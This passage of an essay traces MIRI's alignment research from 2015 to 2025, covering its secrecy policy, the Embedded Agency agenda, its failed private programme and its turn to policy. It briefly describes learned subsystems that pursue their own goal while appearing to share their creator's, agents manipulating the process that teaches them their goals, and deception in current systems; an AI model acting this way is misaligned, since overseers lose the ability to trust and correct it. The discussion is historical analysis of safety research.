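where η sets the size of the step. This moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The method works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody decides how the finished network will reason or what it will aim at. Soares compared it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced brains that care about ice cream and video games. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent whose results people could understand and direct. Soares did not expect it to compete with machine learning on speed or cost.

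The new research grew out of the old. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of it around 2015, and Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either. Previously, MIRI had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could also use good engineers, who would test its ideas in software. In its December 2019 appeal, MIRI (2019) credited donors with helping it double its research team in two years.

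### Private by default

By November 2018 MIRI kept most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares could not tell in advance whether a theory of alignment would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a program calculates with lower and upper bounds, so if a number is between 4 and 9, the program returns 2 and 3 as the bounds on its square root. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so the method is safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

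He also reported that researchers thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. He wanted them to spend their time on new results rather than explaining half-finished ones. He expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors that the work deserved their money.

Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI until 2024, later disagreed with some colleagues about how secrecy affected the speed of research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that his impression was that this slows it down significantly. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. In 2016 an outside reviewer had found gaps in one of MIRI's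 proofs, but under the policy nobody outside could check the private work in the same way.

### The first agenda restated

The public research continued under a new description. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant regrouped the problems of 2014 around the single question of how an agent can reason and act when it is a small part of the world it is trying to change. They divided this question into four subproblems.

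| Subproblem | What the agent has to do | Related topics in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare actions when it will in fact take only one | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world much larger than itself | Realistic world models, logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | Create a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals | Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility |
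| Subsystem alignment | Keep its own parts from working against it | None |

One of their examples shows how easily a reasoner can go wrong about itself. An agent that knows its own code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let A be the bill it takes, U the money it gets, and P the statement

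$$(A=5\rightarrow U=5)\ \wedge\ (A=10\rightarrow U=0).$$

Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's theory can prove this. By Löb's theorem the theory then proves P, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 procedure avoided this kind of error when it judged its own choice, but an agent that uses proofs slightly differently makes it.

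Subsystem alignment was the main addition. An agent trying to save the world might create a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and the subsystem might propose plans that earn more by destroying the world. Demski and Garrabrant thought a subsystem with a conflicting goal could also arise by accident. A search through a rich enough set of possible programs may settle on one that pursues its own goal and has a reason to appear to share the searcher's. Gradient descent is such a search, so the problem applies to neural networks. In its 2018 appeal, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on the subject by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, among the larger results to expect. The paper appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and MIRI recommended it to donors that year as an introduction to the field.

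### "Largely failed"

The private research did not last as long. In December 2019 MIRI still described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part that had most excited him had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before general AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

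MIRI did not leave the programme for lack of money. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it chose not to hold a winter appeal. It spent more than $7.4 million that year, nearly eight times its 2014 budget.

Because the technical details stayed private, outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the theory of 2014, but it shows that MIRI, even with a larger team and ample funds, could not turn its way of thinking into a working alternative to gradient descent in about three years.

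The public work did better. Garrabrant developed *Cartesian frames* to replace models like AIXI, in which an agent and its environment exchange signals through a fixed channel. In a Cartesian frame, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. Kosoy and Alexander Appel worked on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of reasoning for an agent whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one, which had been a difficulty with Solomonoff's method. MIRI also reported that Kosoy and Appel's paper on estimating quantities that take too long to calculate, which Open Philanthropy had reviewed as a draft, had been published in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

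### From mathematics back to outreach

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. It kept the agent-foundations team at the same size. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its communications plan, published that May, MIRI stated the goal more bluntly as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development.

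Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The second was that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, though more likely to work than any other plan he knew of.

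This reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to cut back its outreach because more of it might add little. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further than the rest of the institute. According to a note in the update, both now believed that people should become more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers, before attempting technical alignment.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, published her disagreement in the same document. She thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term, and she wanted it to do more experiments and technical work on safety standards. She mentioned using its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more harshly that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

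In the update, MIRI promised to continue alignment research, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute was supporting several technical programmes. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered but rejected giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group for which MIRI would only administer restricted funds, as it had for AI Impacts. MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar". Demski, one of those who lost their jobs, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that the process had taken up much of his research time that year.

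MIRI again had money and had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. In December 2024 it expected to spend $6.5–7 million in 2025, up from $5.6 million, and to have more communications specialists and governance researchers (MIRI 2024).

### Who carried on

MIRI said the departing team would continue as independent researchers. Demski kept working on the first agenda's hardest question, which is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safe properties. In 2018 Soares had reported a solution to the original version of this problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In 2024 Demski still considered the general problem the main part of his research, and he also wanted to apply it to people, to find out when they can justifiably trust an AI system.

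In August 2024 he had not secured any funding and had opened a page for monthly donations. The highest tier was initially $50, and one reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. He then added a $500 tier, and somebody soon signed up for it. In 2025 he and two co-authors published theorems that rest on assumptions they considered too strong.

Other parts of the programme have also continued without MIRI, including research on agents that predict one another and on the shutdown problem. Scattered researchers now do this work on a small scale, whereas MIRI once had a dedicated team.

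### The forecast of 2016

Open Philanthropy had reported a "strong consensus" among its advisers that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The part of this condition about method has held so far. As of October 2026, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and no other method has produced comparable ones. The part about timing is still open, since half of the 20 years remain and AI has not yet changed society that much. But MIRI's own researchers came to expect a similar timeline. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of them estimated when general AI would arrive. The median was nine years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

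MIRI therefore closed the team for nearly the same reason the advisers had doubted its work. The advisers, however, preferred safety research on existing machine learning, while Yudkowsky and Soares did not think any technical research would succeed in time.

The advisers have also been right so far about usefulness. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory", and developers have since built their leading systems without either. He added that such use was never the purpose. For him, logical induction mattered because it gave a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. This is a real intellectual gain, but much less than the foundation for safe AI that MIRI had hoped for in its first agenda.

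Other researchers took up MIRI's problems and vocabulary more than its theorems. DeepMind researchers worked with Armstrong on machines that people can safely interrupt, and in 2020 on how an agent can manipulate the process that teaches it its goal. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He thought a later research push involving many people had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020–21, so he may have meant either the end of the 2017 work or an attempt to replace it. But Rice and Manheim observed in 2022 that none of the academic disciplines that agent-foundations research draws on had embraced or fully evaluated it.

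### Did deep learning change the argument?

MIRI still holds that a theory is needed. In the 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that people know far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they will need to. MIRI thinks most research on the problem either avoids the central difficulties or assumes them away. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

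In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, one critic quoted Clara Collier's review of the book. Collier argued that MIRI's story had not changed, even though AI in 2025 was completely different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. She thought this difference might count against MIRI, because the most advanced systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. Another commenter argued that a claim as specific as human extinction has to be based on how actual AI systems work.

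Sabien replied that the kind of AI had never been central to Yudkowsky's case. He argued that any system powerful enough to do what people most want would be very hard to make safe, even if it were built from well-understood parts, and that deep learning made this worse because developers now grow systems they don't understand. He also thought that deception and other misbehaviour in existing systems confirmed MIRI's predictions.

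His reply is a better defence of the warning than of the research programme. A danger can exist whatever the system's design, but a theory of ideal reasoning helps engineers only if they can build a system according to it or use it to understand the one they have. The method developers chose rules out building to the theory for now, and nobody has yet shown that the theory can be used to understand a large neural network.

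A commenter on the 2024 update criticised MIRI for giving up on theory too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter thought alignment might need a change of concepts like the one Einstein made in physics. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest that had led them to it. The commenter thought that more people with different starting points could find a similar change for alignment within ten years.
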